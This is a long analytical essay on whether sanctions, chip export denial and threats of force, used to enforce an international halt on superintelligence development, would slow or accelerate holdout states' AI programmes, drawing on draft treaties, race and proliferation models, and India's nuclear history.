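# Does coercive pressure to join an AI halt speed up rivals' national AI programmes?

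## How an AI halt could be enforced on states outside it

An AI halt is an international agreement to stop AI development beyond a set level of capability or computing power. No such agreement exists. Proposals for one respond to the prospect of artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that would greatly outperform people at almost all economically relevant thinking, and to the fear that its developers could lose control of it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can do it safely and the public strongly supports it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), a game-theoretic study of whether states might accept such a pause, cites polling in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is shown to be safe and controllable.

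A halt that binds only its members may achieve little. Anthony Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2023) that developers can generally get round a local ban by moving. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a pause by the United States alone might buy around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They think a joint US-Chinese halt that nobody enforced on third countries would probably last a couple of years, until the next closest developer reached the same point. Both figures measure the time others would need to reach the 2025 frontier, and Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how far beyond it superintelligence lies.

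Most proposals therefore include some way of pressing states that stay out. Coercive pressure means punitive measures other states take to make a state change its policy, such as refusing it chips, sanctioning it, or shutting it out of markets and research. This could backfire if a government sees the pressure as containment, a policy of holding back a rival's power whatever its conduct. The government may then respond with a crash programme, a state-directed project that puts speed ahead of cost and caution.

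### The draft agreement of November 2025

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose staff think that superintelligence built with current methods would most likely end in catastrophe. They drafted an example treaty with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. The United States and China would be the first two members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus, and each could veto the decisions of a technical body that runs inspections and updates the rules. Scher and colleagues expect these two powers to bring in nearly all other states, partly by offering benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure, and by imposing economic sanctions where benefits fail.

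The draft limits the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It prohibits any training run above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Runs below 10^22 are unrestricted. Further training of existing models is prohibited above 10^23 FLOP. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24.

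A FLOP limit is hard to enforce unless inspectors can find the machines. The draft requires every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (an Nvidia AI chip; sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025) to be in a declared and monitored facility. Scher and colleagues chose this threshold so that hidden clusters would be too slow to matter. On fairly optimistic assumptions, sixteen H100s would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24.

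Articles I and VI are the important clauses for states outside the agreement. Article I reserves to parties the right to own or operate AI chips and chip factories that could, without supervision, lead to ASI. Article VI sets a presumption of denial for any sale to a non-party of AI chips or the equipment for making them. It also requires authorisation for sales of other advanced chips, defined as anything made on a 28-nanometre process or finer, which includes ordinary smartphone processors. A non-party could still rent monitored chips in member countries over the internet, though Scher and colleagues note that members could withdraw this access too. They present the right to hold chips as a positive incentive to join.

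Leaving is harder than staying out, because a state that withdraws must give twelve months' notice and, in that time, hand over or disable its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the weak point in this arrangement, noting that North Korea left the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons and that the sanctions that followed did not stop its programme.

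### Two other designs

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same thresholds and presumption of denial for non-parties as MIRI's draft, but differs in who decides. Its Executive Council has fifteen seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states from different regions, and most decisions need only a majority. This might matter a good deal to a hesitant government, because it could at least hope for a seat, whereas under MIRI's draft it would be bound by rules that Washington and Beijing can rewrite between themselves.

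*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* sets out a plan by two advocacy groups, Conjecture and ControlAI, for an agreement that begins without either superpower. It would take effect once its signatories accounted for at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population. Members would then restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. They would raise these penalties together, on a published schedule, as a non-member crossed successive red lines in AI research. The groups hope that each new member will raise the economic penalty for staying out, until one superpower finds that it can gain an advantage over the other by joining. They concede that timing is critical, because once a superpower believes that superintelligence is within reach and would bring total victory, even complete economic isolation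 may not stop it.

Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, credits the plan with honesty about what such a policy would take, but thinks it is unworkable because it has no off-ramps and members could gain a lot by defecting. He also expects Washington to take offence if the idea merely became prominent, since it would look like an attempt to bypass American voters and regulate American industry. But Washington could take offence without speeding up its AI programme, and only a speed-up would defeat the purpose of the pressure.

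The designs also differ in which states they leave outside. If the United States and China both sign, the holdouts are mostly states with small AI programmes and little or no chip industry. Under the middle-power plan, the two countries with the largest programmes start outside. The record of chip controls on China most resembles a third case, in which America and its allies reach an agreement that China refuses to join.

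### The instruments, from chip denial to force

The three texts draw on much the same set of tools. The table puts them in rough order of severity.

| Instrument | What it withholds or destroys | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of AI chips and chipmaking equipment | New computing power and the means of producing it at home | Both draft treaties; the starting point of the middle-power plan |
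| Cut-off from rented chips and foreign AI models | Computing power and AI services abroad | An optional extension in Scher and colleagues |
| Import restrictions on AI services | Foreign customers for the state's AI firms | The middle-power plan |
| Targeted sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans | Trade for chosen firms, money held abroad, travel and the contacts that come with it | Both draft treaties; targeted sanctions also in the middle-power plan |
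| Broad embargo, then full economic isolation | Ordinary trade and finance | The middle-power plan |
| Cyber sabotage, seizure of chips | Computing power that the state already has | Both draft treaties |
| Military strikes | The data centres and other facilities themselves | Both draft treaties; the middle-power plan claims a right of self-defence in extreme cases |

Both draft treaties would deny chips to every non-party from the start, including states with no interest in superintelligence. Article XII of MIRI's draft also permits harsher Protective Actions, including sabotage, seizure and strikes, but only where there is credible evidence that a state or group is working towards superintelligence or is about to. Except in emergencies, sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council come first. A state that uses force must publish its reasons, name the activities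 it is targeting, state the conditions under which it will stop, and stop when they are met.

Article XII also obliges parties not to treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation and not to retaliate. This obligation binds only the parties, but the most likely targets of force are states that never signed, and they would judge a strike on their data centres by their own standards.

Under the heading *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue on their site mainly that a government which understood the danger would want to sign, because nobody gains from a technology that kills its owner. They allow that a leader might see the odds differently, for example as a 95% chance of great power and a 5% chance of extinction, and take the gamble. They want an alliance of major powers to give such a state clear warnings and to use force if it continues. Whether warnings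 would be enough depends on why the state refuses. They may be if it doesn't understand the risk, but if it distrusts the coalition, threats can look like proof that it was right to.

States could also use force without a treaty. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarises a forecast by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival nears superintelligence alone, and will launch cyberattacks on its data centres or strike its computing and energy infrastructure. If the forecast is right, a state considering a race to superintelligence already risks such attacks, and a halt would mainly add rules about when they are allowed.

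### Why a few states can withhold advanced chips

The case for starting with chips is that few firms can make them. Scher and colleagues describe the supply chain as it stood in 2025. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, fabricates around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, the main processors. Most AI chips come from versions of its five-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants support. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors depend on. A government with authority over one of these firms can hold up every later stage of production. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that states controlling the chain could refuse advanced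 chips to any country that became a "compute haven", a place where developers escape regulation. Leicht, who doubts that middle powers can steer American AI, grants that those in the semiconductor supply chain have real leverage, though he thinks using it would be economic suicide.

Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China, and they note that China has an emerging domestic supply chain that produces some notable AI chips. They also cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of capability drops threefold each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 1.2 × 10^22 after four years, which sixteen H100s could manage in roughly nine days. MIRI's draft restricts research on better algorithms for this reason, but the restriction would not bind a state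 outside the agreement. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) concludes that, in the long run, better algorithms will probably let developers build ASI on widely accessible hardware, even under an agreement that inspectors can verify. Denying chips to states outside a halt would therefore work only for a limited time, and it is unclear how long.

### Two claims about pressure

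Opponents of coercive enforcement claim that pressure speeds up a national programme because the government pays for domestic suppliers to replace unreliable foreign ones, gives AI a higher political priority, and may decide to hurry before harsher measures arrive. Supporters claim that pressure slows the programme enough to gain time, because even a well-funded government cannot quickly replace machines that only one company in the world knows how to build. The early reports from China fit the supporters' claim. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of the lessons of Cold War export controls for controls on China, relays accounts of equipment shortages, severe bottlenecks and limited yields of usable chips at Chinese chipmakers.

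The two sides often measure different things. Effort is the money, people and political priority a state puts into a programme. Capability is what the programme can do at a given date, such as how many chips it makes, how much computing power it has, or how well its models perform. A new state fund for semiconductors is evidence of effort but not yet of capability.

A hypothetical case shows the difference. A state buys 100 units of computing power a year from abroad and makes none. Other states then cut off its supply. It invests heavily in factories that produce 10 units in the first year and double their output every year after that. The totals, ignoring wear and obsolescence, are as follows.

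| Year | Total with imports | Total after the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 |
| 2 | 200 | 30 |
| 3 | 300 | 70 |
| 4 | 400 | 150 |
| 5 | 500 | 310 |
| 6 | 600 | 630 |

Under denial, the state's effort is higher from the first year, but its capability is lower for five years and higher from the sixth. An analyst could therefore correctly report in year three that denial worked and in year eight that it backfired. The timing of this reversal depends heavily on how fast domestic output grows. If it grows 30% a year instead of 100%, the state does not catch up with its imported total until year fifteen.

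How much time is enough depends on what the halt is for. Scher and colleagues think that a five-year pause might cut the risk substantially but might still be too short, and they plan for one that could last decades. In the invented case with fast growth, denial would work well for a five-year halt, but over twenty years it would leave the coalition facing a stronger outsider that no longer needed the coalition's chips, unless the outsider had joined by then.

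The middle column of the table shows what would have happened without the pressure. With real states, analysts can only estimate this, and much of the disagreement is about those estimates. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, has cited this as a reason to doubt that a pause is in a country's interest. The announcement could also be a reaction to chip controls, or something a large technology company would have done anyway. To tell these apart, an analyst needs a comparison, such as Alibaba's earlier plans or similar firms in countries that faced no controls.

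### Denial and conditional pressure

Technology denial means refusing a state goods, tools or knowledge regardless of what it does. Conditional pressure is denial or sanctions that end if the state joins the agreement. The halt proposals mostly use conditional pressure. A state that signs MIRI's draft can buy AI chips with a presumption of approval, in exchange for accepting inspections and giving up frontier training. But chipmaking equipment carries no such presumption, even for members. The Executive Council must approve each sale by consensus, weighing the risk that the buyer will divert the equipment or withdraw from the agreement. The United States or China could therefore still block sales to a country that joined in order to build its own chip industry.

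Export controls are laws that forbid the sale of listed goods abroad or require a licence for it. China Kennisnetwerk (2026), a Dutch research network on China, says they have changed over the past decade from a specialised tool of arms control and non-proliferation into a broad means of keeping strategic economic advantages. It says China was at first mainly a target of these controls and has lately used them too. The multilateral control regimes are neutral between countries and rest on shared security reasons. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, warns that controls which single out particular states or serve purely strategic interests put the regimes' legitimacy at risk. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes governments increasingly imposing controls alone and even bargaining over them in trade deals.

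A trade deal does set terms for lifting controls, so the chip controls on China have not been pure denial in every respect. But they came with no AI agreement for Beijing to join, so it could not end them by accepting limits on its AI programme. Their effects on Chinese effort and capability are therefore evidence about pressure without that way out. Conditional pressure might provoke less of a response because the target could end it by complying, though it might provoke just as much if Beijing, after years of denial, did not believe the offer.

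## Models of when denial speeds up or slows a rival

The cut-off example above assumed that imports would have stayed flat. In a second example, also with invented numbers, supply grows either way, but denial lowers it at first and then makes it grow faster. Without denial, a state obtains 100 units of compute (processing power for training and running AI models) in the first year, and its supply grows 25% a year. Under denial, it makes 40 units in the first year, and its output grows 60% a year.

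| Year | Annual supply without denial | Annual supply under denial | Total without denial | Total under denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| 2 | 125 | 64 | 225 | 104 |
| 3 | 156 | 102 | 381 | 206 |
| 4 | 195 | 164 | 577 | 370 |
| 5 | 244 | 262 | 821 | 632 |
| 6 | 305 | 419 | 1,126 | 1,052 |
| 7 | 381 | 671 | 1,507 | 1,723 |

Annual chip supply under denial overtakes supply without denial in year five, and cumulative supply does so in year seven. The stock of working chips would overtake between those two points, because chips wear out. If the state lost a quarter of its stock each year, this would happen in year six.

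If denial raises growth only to 40%, the state's annual supply pulls ahead in year ten and its cumulative supply in year twelve. If growth stays at 25% or falls, the state never catches up.

For annual supply there is an exact rule. Let L be the share of supply that the state loses at first, g its growth rate without denial, and h its growth rate under denial. The two supplies are level after this many years, counted from the first:

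ln(1 / (1 − L)) ÷ ln((1 + h) / (1 + g))

With L at 60%, g at 25% and h at 60%, this gives 3.7 years, so the state is first ahead in year five. A deeper initial cut delays the crossing. With growth still at 60%, the state would first be ahead in year eleven if denial left it 10 units, and in year three if denial left it 70. Denial helps a halt if the crossing comes after the halt has achieved its purpose.

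Under the rule, the deepest possible cut seems best unless deeper cuts also cause faster growth. Suppose a mild control leaves the state 70 units of compute, and its firms keep buying abroad much as before, so supply still grows 25% a year. The state then stays 30% below its old path permanently. A strict control leaves it 40 units but persuades the government to pay for a domestic industry that grows 60% a year. After four years, the state has a total of 370 units under the strict control and 404 under the mild one. After five, it has 632 under the strict control and 574 under the mild one. Strict controls can therefore backfire where milder ones would not, but this result depends entirely on the assumption that only the strict control triggers the investment.

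### How much growth denial causes

There are good reasons to expect some extra growth. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that firms without high-end chips have an incentive to find ways of using more low-grade ones, and that the American restrictions strengthen China's incentive to build a supply chain free of the United States. This would be very hard, but over time it could produce a wholly separate chain, which would make it harder for governments to govern AI through compute. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, estimate that R&D spending rose 49.1% at Chinese firms affected by a 2007 American export control on goods with military uses. *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, predicts that the current American restrictions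 will probably speed up China's push for independence. R&D spending and a push for independence are both forms of effort, but the rule above requires the growth rate of output.

A model of denial also needs an estimate of the growth that denial caused, which is smaller than the growth that follows denial if the state was already investing. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a Washington think tank that defends American semiconductor controls, argues that China's drive for self-sufficiency predates them, since they only began to take shape after 2019. It says the controls made Beijing's existing plans much harder to carry out.

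The example changes if this is right. Suppose that 40 of the state's original 100 units came from its own factories, that their output would have grown 60% a year anyway, and that denial removed only the imports. The state still makes 40, 64 and then 102 units, as in the table, but it is worse off every year than it would have been without denial, because it has lost the imports. An analyst who looked only at factory output could not tell this case from the original one. Measurements of Chinese chip output have this problem.

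A government may also welcome denial for its own reasons. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automating policy analysis, includes a simulation of the American chip controls of 2022 in which language models played 13 actors. The simulated Chinese government used containment to justify self-reliance and preferred to keep the controls, while the simulated Chinese chipmakers and AI labs wanted to adjust them. This is weak evidence, because the designers gave each actor its documented record and the results may simply repeat it.

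### How long denial has to last

People who agree about the growth rates can still disagree about the policy because they expect powerful AI at different times. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* contrasts two views of the American controls. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted extremely powerful AI by 2026 or 2027, and on that timetable strong controls make sense. Ben Thompson, author of the technology newsletter Stratechery, questioned whether they would work if AI took a decade or longer, since China could use the time to develop its own manufacturing.

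An AI halt is much closer to Thompson's case, because a coalition that wants nobody to reach powerful AI needs denial to hold until the holdout joins or the danger passes. Someone who wants America to get there first needs it to hold only until America does, which may be two or three years.

The time needed to deploy inspection technology gives one estimate of the minimum. Chips that count their own computations would let inspectors check an agreement without relying on declarations, but nobody has built a working prototype. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) reports an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such chips and four more years for them to become widespread, or five and a half to eight years in total. In the example, a state whose output grows 60% a year would overtake its old annual supply before the end of the faster schedule, while at 40% it would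 still be behind at the end of the slower one. Ansari adds that these timelines are about as long as the period in which chipmaking will stay concentrated enough for such governance to work.

### Models of export controls

The arithmetic treats growth as a given number, but governments choose how strict to make controls and how to respond to them. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, tries to account for this. *The Silicon Sword Hanging Over China's Head* uses Stackelberg games, in which one player moves first and the other responds after seeing the move. The United States moves first by choosing how strict its controls are, on a continuous scale. The article concludes that America's lead in semiconductors lets it force China into difficult trade-offs. This conclusion depends on the lead and on allies also applying the controls. According to the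 article's notes, allies that depend too heavily on Washington can become trapped in policies against their own interests. If the controls shrink the lead, the same controls will give the United States less leverage each year.

*Export Controls Game* (Yea, 2024) models states that use controls to balance security against economic interests, in a setting where China answers semiconductor controls by restricting raw materials. A holdout that supplies something the coalition needs can therefore make denial expensive to maintain. Most small states outside a US-Chinese agreement would have little to withhold, but China would have a good deal to withhold if it stayed outside an American-led one.

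In two economic models, denial benefits the technology leader most when the technological gap is wide. Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025) use a "guns-versus-butter" model, in which a leader and a laggard each divide resources between arms and ordinary production. The leader has an incentive to block a transfer of dual-use technology when the initial gap is large, the countries' output is insecure, and the laggard has a fairly limited capacity to absorb the newest technology. *Did US Multinationals Transfer Too Much Technology to China* (2025) models joint ventures between American and Chinese firms. The ventures leak technology, but they also encourage innovation by giving American firms a larger market and fees from their partners. In the long run the harm from leakage outweighs these benefits, so restrictions raise American innovation. Restricting ventures in industries where the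 gap is large is better policy than banning them all.

A wide technology gap probably also helps a halt, because a state that is far behind takes longer to replace what it has lost. But the two models measure the leader's gains, and a leader could gain from a policy that also sped up its rival's AI programme. A halt coalition would count that policy as a failure.

*Technological Rivalry and Optimal Dynamic Policy in an Open Economy*, by Bai, Jin and Lu, models technology as accumulating through R&D. In the model, a country has reasons to influence where and when foreigners innovate, even if private firms already allocate their research efficiently. For a halt, this suggests that a coalition should consider which industries denial will push a rival's researchers into. Denying chips without restricting algorithms, for example, could lead more of them to work on algorithms.

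### Models of races

Race models concern what competitors do to finish first, especially how much safety they give up. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman imagine several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some capability and chooses how careful to be, and care slows it down. The team with the highest capability minus care wins, and the probability that its AI is safe equals its level of care. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 it does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

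Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D and chooses care s. The follower can let the leader win and get (1 − e)s, or cut its own care to just under s − D, win, and get about s − D. It lets the leader win as long as s is no more than D/e. The leader can therefore choose care as high as D/e, up to a maximum of 1, without the follower undercutting it.

This result implies that denial can either lower or raise the risk of disaster. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, so the leader's care is 0.6 and the risk is 40%. If denial only widens the lead to 0.4, care rises to 0.8 and the risk halves to 20%. But if denial also raises enmity to 0.8, care falls to 0.5 and the risk rises to 50%. The outcome depends on whether pressure changes the lead more than it changes enmity, which we cannot learn from the model.

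In other models, different factors drive the race. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a 2022 model by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe that combines the security dilemma of nuclear arms races, in which states weigh power against catastrophic risk, with the uncertainty and first-mover advantages of patent races. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that in a model by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms keep racing indefinitely when the shared risk of disaster is low but not when it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms in the model to hold a slower pace. If states behave similarly, a holdout's belief about the danger of superintelligence could matter more than the cost of sanctions.

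There is also a little experimental evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development while competing with an opponent. Those who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Denial deliberately puts a rival behind, so the finding suggests that a halt coalition could push its rival towards unsafe development. But unsafe development gave the participants a way to catch up, and a state without enough chips may not have that option, however little it spends on safety. The participants were also individuals in a game, with less to lose than a government.

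A halt differs from all these races because its members have stopped. A state outside the agreement is no longer racing them to superintelligence and could in principle take its time. If it hurries, this is probably because it expects the members to stop it.

### Arming under the threat of attack

Models of nuclear proliferation deal with this situation directly. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), by Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe, models a state that can work on a nuclear weapon and an opponent that sees its progress imperfectly. The opponent can bargain or attack. Because war is costly, the opponent has reason to wait while the weapon seems distant and to attack only when the programme seems close to success. A state that advances faster than its opponent realises can therefore finish before an attack comes.

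In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro focus on whether an opponent can see a state's investment in arms. If it can, the threat of preventive war deters the state from arming, and there is peace. If it cannot, the state may be tempted to arm secretly and present the result as a fait accompli, and the opponent may attack on suspicion, even if the state is not arming.

In a simple example with invented payoffs, a state gains 100 if it finishes a programme and loses 10 by attempting it. If its opponent detects the programme in time, a strike stops it and the state loses a further 60. The state gains on average from trying if the chance of detection is below about 56%. Harsher strikes lower that threshold, but a state that feels threatened by the coalition will probably value superintelligence more, which raises it. A threat can therefore encourage the programme it was meant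 to stop.

Detection also affects the choice of instruments. Cutting off a state's access to rented chips takes away compute, but inspectors also lose their view of its work, and the state gains a reason to build in secret. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that racing will increase secrecy in any case.

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities and their own, which seems to contradict Debs and Monteiro's result. The results differ because Armstrong's teams cannot punish each other, so knowing that a race is close only encourages them to cut corners. In Debs and Monteiro's model the opponent can strike, so visibility deters. Transparency would therefore make a halt safer only if its members were able and willing to enforce it.

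### The incentive to dash

A state has the strongest reason to hurry when it expects pressure to tighten and thinks it can finish before then. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft agreement of November 2025, admits in a post defending the draft that a state which believes it can reach superintelligence before others can stop it "may decide to take the risk and dash for the finish line". Other countries would then probably sabotage the project. But if they had their own hardware and doubted that sabotage would work, they might abandon the agreement and join the race.

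In another invented example, a state can finish a programme in six years at a normal pace or three years with a crash programme. Each year, the coalition has some chance of stopping the programme. The table shows how likely the state is to finish.

| Chance of being stopped each year | Normal pace, six years | Crash programme, three years | Gain from hurrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 74% | 86% | 12 points |
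| 40% throughout | 5% | 22% | 17 points |
| 5% for three years, then 40% | 19% | 86% | 67 points |

Constant pressure, whether light or severe, gives the state only a modest reason to hurry. Expected tightening gives it a very large one, but only if it can finish before the pressure tightens. If its crash programme took five years, it would have a 31% chance of finishing under the tightening schedule, again a gain of only 12 points. That might not justify a crash programme, which is more expensive and probably more dangerous.

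This is a problem for any coalition that escalates gradually. MIRI's draft normally puts force last, which reduces the harm to states that pose no threat, but a state nearing the threshold can then expect much harsher treatment soon. Bas and Coe's patient opponent creates the same pattern by waiting until the weapon is nearly finished.

A state's incentive to rush also depends on what triggers tougher penalties. If penalties rise on fixed dates, a state can escape the worst of them by moving faster. Under the Conjecture and ControlAI plan, they rise when a state crosses red lines, so moving faster also brings the penalties forward. That should weaken the incentive to rush, provided the members can see when a state crosses a line.

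The MIRI team's main answer is to make a quick finish impossible. A state without large numbers of chips could not train frontier models in a reasonable time, and its existing chips would wear out and become obsolete. The team therefore calls it vital that countries with very many advanced chips join, and would offer inducements first and impose sanctions if those fail. In terms of the table, early denial lengthens the crash programme, which removes most of the gain from hurrying. Announcing denial in advance has the opposite effect, because the state can stockpile chips first. The team concedes that research on hardware and algorithms outside the coalition could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in compute, though it thinks this would take a state with few chips many years.

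The danger is greatest with a state that already has a large stock of chips and a strong AI programme, such as China outside an American-led agreement.

### Threats need a credible promise to stop

Thomas Schelling, an American economist who shaped the modern theory of coercion, argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat has to come with an assurance that the target won't be punished if he complies. A guard who threatens to shoot an intruder gives him a reason to halt only if the intruder believes that halting will keep him safe.

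Conditional pressure has the same structure. Suppose a state loses P under pressure and C by giving up its AI programme, and it thinks there is a probability q that the coalition will lift the pressure once it complies. It loses P if it refuses, and C plus a (1 − q) chance of losing P if it complies, so it gains from complying only if q × P is greater than C. With C at 40 and P at 100, the state must think it more than 40% likely that the coalition will keep its word. If it thinks this only 20% likely, P has to exceed 200, and if it does not believe the promise at all, no amount of pressure is enough.

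Adding pressure can also make the promise less believable, since very harsh measures look like containment. Suppose the coalition raises P from 100 to 150, and the state's trust falls from 50% to 25%. The product drops from 50 to 37.5, which is below C, so a state that would have joined now refuses. The formula assumes that pressure hurts a state no more after it complies than before. It could hurt more, because a state that has given up its large clusters has less to bargain with.

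MIRI's draft contains some assurances, such as easier chip purchases for members and conditions for stopping any use of force. The MIRI team also proposes rewards, such as access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial uses. Other terms may worry a hesitant government. The technical body can change the computing thresholds and research restrictions immediately when it sees a security risk, and its changes last for 30 days unless the Executive Council objects. A state that withdraws is still subject to Protective Actions if it races for superintelligence. Some of these terms are hard to avoid in an effective halt, but they require a new member to trust the coalition for a long time.

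The team cites Iran as a precedent for dealing with a state that seeks a dangerous technology, because states that feared an Iranian weapon repeatedly sabotaged its nuclear programme. It also notes that Iran had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The team sees the sabotage as enforcement against a member that broke the rules, but a government deciding whether to join an AI halt might see that signing did not stop the attacks.

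Inspections can narrow this gap by letting a state prove that it has stopped. They also make attacks based on suspicion alone less likely, which is the danger in Debs and Monteiro's model when investment is hidden. But Ansari finds that the hardware most needed to verify a treaty is also the least mature. Until it exists, a coalition would have to rely on visits, declarations and intelligence, and a target state would have less reason to believe that complying will end the pressure.

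## Nuclear programmes under technology denial: India, Pakistan, Iran and North Korea

For half a century, governments have tried to keep other states from building nuclear weapons by refusing them reactors, fuel and machine parts. India, Pakistan, Iran and North Korea all continued their nuclear programmes despite such refusals. Their histories are some of the best evidence on how a determined state reacts to denial, but they are hard to interpret because most of these states had reasons to want a bomb before they were denied technology.

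A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. A state gets plutonium by running uranium fuel in a reactor, then separating the plutonium from the used fuel in a reprocessing plant. It gets highly enriched uranium by raising the share of the isotope uranium-235 from 0.7% to about 90%, usually with gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at very high speed. Suppliers have mostly refused to sell reprocessing and enrichment plants, but they have been more willing to sell reactors if the buyer accepts safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

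If a state decided to pursue a weapon before technology denial began, denial cannot have caused that decision. It may still have changed the programme's methods, secrecy or speed.

### India

Sarkar's *Ploughshares and Swords* (2022), an archival history of India's nuclear programme up to the 1980s, argues that India's leaders wanted freedom of action. They bought from many suppliers at once and favoured technology that could serve both power stations and weapons. Sarkar dates Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's decision to test a nuclear device to 1972, when Gandhi was politically strong after India's victory over Pakistan the year before. American diplomats explained the test as an attempt to distract Indians from a rail strike and other domestic troubles, but most of those troubles came after the decision. India's leaders had more lasting worries about China, which had beaten India in a border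 war in 1962, tested a bomb in 1964, and was by 1972 on better terms with both Pakistan and the United States.

India exploded a nuclear device in the Rajasthan desert on 18 May 1974 and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor supplied by Canada. The United States had provided its heavy water, which lets a reactor run on natural uranium. Canada suspended nuclear cooperation at once, leaving India with an unfinished power reactor in Rajasthan. Washington said little in public, and the next month a consortium of aid donors raised its annual pledge to India by $200 million, to $1.4 billion, because high oil prices had hurt the economy. In private, American officials began talks with other exporters, and seven of them met in London in 1975 to agree on common export controls. This group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). Its members did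 not need to belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so France could take part.

Canada was at first willing to resume nuclear cooperation if India met certain conditions. The two governments began negotiating in March 1975 and initialled an agreement a year later, but Canada ended the cooperation permanently two months after that. India's foreign secretary, J. S. Mehta, called this a breach of faith and wrote that India had been willing to accept stronger safeguards on the Rajasthan plant. He also defended India's right to carry out the 1974 explosion and rejected Canada's view that a peaceful explosion was no different from a bomb. India refused a French request to promise that no French-supplied material would be used in any future explosion. Suppliers wanted India to give up explosions, while India was offering closer inspection of particular plants, so a deal may have been further away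 than Mehta suggested.

India put its effort into replacing imports rather than into a crash weapons programme, and it did not test again for 24 years. The Canadian-built reactor Rajasthan-1, which started in 1973, became the model for later Indian reactors outside international inspection, according to the Wisconsin Project's *India Nuclear Milestones*. The copying was slow, with a second reactor at the site starting in 1981, two more in 2000 and another two in 2010. *An end to 40 years of mistrust over nuclear aspirations*, a column in The Tribune on India's reconciliation with Canada, describes scientists struggling for years to master the technology and a power programme "stymied for decades" by a lack of fuel and technology upgrades.

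Denial probably explains much of this delay, but not all of it. India was poor and had little good uranium ore, and its planners had promised too much well before the cut-off. Homi Bhabha, who founded the programme, had forecast 8,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 1980. When Canada withdrew in 1974, India had a few hundred megawatts.

India's weapons programme lost much less, because Canada could withhold engineers and parts but could not take CIRUS back. In 1985 India started Dhruva, a larger research reactor of its own, which gave it more uninspected plutonium. It prepared a test in 1995 but called it off under American pressure, then tested five devices in May 1998. After 1985 the timing of tests depended mostly on politics, since India already had the means to carry them out.

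Denial also gave India something to bargain with. Homi Sethna, who ran its Department of Atomic Energy, told American officials that India had turned down requests from Brazil, Argentina and Egypt for sensitive technology, but that he did not know how long this would last. India mostly did hold back, but a state that has developed its own technology can sell it without other countries' permission.

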